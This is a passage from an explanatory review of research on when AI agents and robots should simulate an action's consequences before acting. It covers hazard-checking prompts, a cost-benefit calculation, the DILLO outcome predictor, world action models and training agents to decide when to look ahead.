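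One condition used a prompt with instructions to predict how each action would change the kitchen, check for problems and revise the action if necessary. Irreversible failures fell from 0.55 to 0.30 per plan for GPT-5.4 and from 1.03 to 0.26 for Claude Opus 4.6. The share of GPT-5.4's plans with no errors rose from 13% to 54%. Llama 3.3 70B, an older and weaker model, barely improved.

Requiring predictions therefore helped here, although it had hurt in the earlier study. The best models were stronger this time, and they made the predictions in their reasoning, which didn't use up any turns.

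Lu and colleagues also gave GPT-5.4 each half of the prompt separately.

| Instructions to GPT-5.4 | Latent failures per plan |
|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 1.11 |
| Track how the kitchen changes | 1.13 |
| Check for hazards | 0.55 |
| Both | 0.34 |

Keeping track of the kitchen did nothing by itself to prevent latent failures. The model also had to score its predictions for harm, as in the five-step procedure. A method that showed the model the real result of each action almost eliminated the errors that stop a plan, but left 1.98 latent failures per plan, because a contaminated board looks the same as a clean one.

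### When a simulation is worth its cost

A simulation is worth running if the harm it can be expected to prevent outweighs the time it takes:

net value = chance that it changes the decision × harm avoided − cost of the time

Suppose a robot is tidying a room, and each simulation takes 3.7 seconds. It is about to move a chair, which has a 2% chance of blocking a door. It will then move a vase, which has a 2% chance of breaking. Simulating each move would reveal three-quarters of these mistakes, so each simulation has a 1.5% chance of usefully changing the robot's decision.

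Moving the chair back would take a minute, so simulating the move first saves 0.015 × 60 = 0.9 seconds on average. The simulation takes 3.7 seconds, so the robot should just move the chair. Nobody can undo breaking the vase, and replacing it would take the owner five hours' work, or 18,000 seconds. Simulating a move that might break it saves 270 seconds on average and is clearly worthwhile.

A faster simulation would be worth running more often. If it took 0.26 seconds, checking the chair would save time too, unless false alarms cancelled out the benefit. For example, if the simulation wrongly rejected one safe move in 20 and each rejection delayed the robot by 30 seconds, the robot would lose about 1.5 seconds per move, more than the 0.9 seconds saved by checking.

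Many simulations can't change the outcome. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Visual Quality*, returned a simulated robot to 48 decision points and tried 16 possible actions from each. At 42 of them, all 16 actions led to the same result, success or failure, so even a perfect forecast would not have helped. At the other six, a randomly chosen action led to success only about 18% of the time, so a good forecast would have helped a lot. All 48 points came early in an attempt, and the choice of action might matter more often later.

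Simulation can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When and How Much to Imagine*, asked a model questions about photographed scenes, such as what it would see after turning left. Generating imagined views for every question raised accuracy from 62.0% to 66.6% but took about 30 times as long. If the model had used the views only when they led to a correct answer, it would have scored 75.3%. These figures imply that the views corrected about 13% of all answers and made about 9% wrong.

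An agent has to estimate the value of a simulation before running it, and overconfidence about success makes that estimate too low. If the robot put the chance of breaking the vase at 0.02% instead of 2%, it would expect the simulation to save only 2.7 seconds and would skip it. An agent may also choose badly even when it knows the stakes. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, a 2025 paper, gave language models the exact reward for a correct answer and the penalty for a wrong one, and found that they still didn't weigh the two rationally.

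### Predicting an outcome without pictures

Much of the computation in simulating an action goes into generating images. A robot's control program, or policy, turns observations into a compact internal state before choosing an action. Pappa, Romani and colleagues (2026) argue in *Describe-Then-Act* that this state and the planned movements already contain enough information to predict whether the action will succeed.

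Their system, DILLO, uses a small language model to read both. The model writes a short description of what will happen, such as the gripper moving away from the drawer, and gives a positive or negative verdict. The policy proposes five sequences of movements, and the robot carries out one with a positive verdict. The smaller of two versions adds 0.26 seconds to each decision. An earlier system that simulated future states and had a vision-language model judge them took 3.70 seconds on more powerful hardware.

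The larger version raised success rates by 3 to 15 percentage points in seven of eight groups of simulated tasks. Its average gain across all eight was 7.0 points. The paper reports an average gain of 9.3 points, which matches the result of using the better version for each group and omitting LIBERO-90, where both versions made the robot slightly worse. The two largest gains, of 15 points each, represent three more successes in 20 attempts.

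DILLO still forecasts what an action will cause, but with less computation. During training, a larger model wrote descriptions based on what happened in a simulator after each action, and DILLO learned to reproduce them. The descriptions seem to matter. Across the five LIBERO groups, the robot averaged 78.9% with the larger version of DILLO, 72.2% when Pappa and colleagues trained that version to give only verdicts, and 74.7% with no check.

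DILLO has two important gaps as a safeguard. It judges whether an action advances the task, not whether it harms anyone, and a policy's internal state could omit a nearby hand that is irrelevant to the task. If all five sequences get a negative verdict, the robot still carries out one of them. A simulation check would have to stop the robot or choose a safe default in that case.

An internal state may also be a poorer guide in unfamiliar conditions. Some robot policies learn to predict video along with their actions. *Fast-WAM* (2026) suggests that this helps mainly during training, so the robot can skip the video when it acts. In *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?*, Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026) compared closely matched policies that did and did not predict video at run time. On familiar tasks, those that predicted video succeeded 97.75% of the time and the others 96.85%. When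 conditions such as the camera angle, lighting or layout changed, the rates fell to 67.72% and 53.75%.

However, the policy didn't need to finish generating the video. In one group of tasks, it got almost all of the benefit from running only the first step of generation, when the future frames were still pure noise. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from preparing to predict the future rather than from generating the frames.

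### Learning when to look ahead

Even a simulator that needs little compute doesn't help an agent much if the agent has learned to skip it. Yu and colleagues trained a small model to decide when to generate imagined views, giving it 1 point for a correct answer and deducting 0.1 for each simulated movement. Suppose the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly without simulating and a 70% chance after simulating three movements. Skipping earns 0.5 points on average and simulating earns 0.4, so the model learns to skip.

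Adding a penalty of 0.5 for wrong answers given without simulating reverses this, because skipping the simulation then earns only 0.25. In the experiment, the penalty raised accuracy from 62.7% to 77.3%. Developers who penalize an agent for taking time but not for making avoidable mistakes may therefore be training it not to simulate.

Han and Qian (2026), in *WM-R1*, trained agents to operate phone apps and let them simulate an action before taking it. Early in training, the agent ran about 4.2 simulations per task, many of them for actions with obvious results. By the end it ran about 1.8, mostly when it was unsure or when a mistake would ruin the rest of the task, and its average reward had more than tripled. The training encouraged this by rewarding successful attempts that used fewer simulations than average and penalising failed attempts that used fewer than average.

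Rats likewise look ahead mostly while they are learning or after a surprise. GPT-5 showed nearly the opposite pattern in the tests by Qian and colleagues. It used the optional simulator in 34% of building-navigation attempts and 20% of lake-crossing attempts, tasks it completed about three-quarters of the time without help. It used the simulator in only 14% of Sokoban attempts and 7% of robot-arm attempts, where it usually failed. Sokoban may have been too hard for looking three moves ahead to help, but GPT-5 also seldom looked ahead in the robot-arm tasks, which took far fewer turns.
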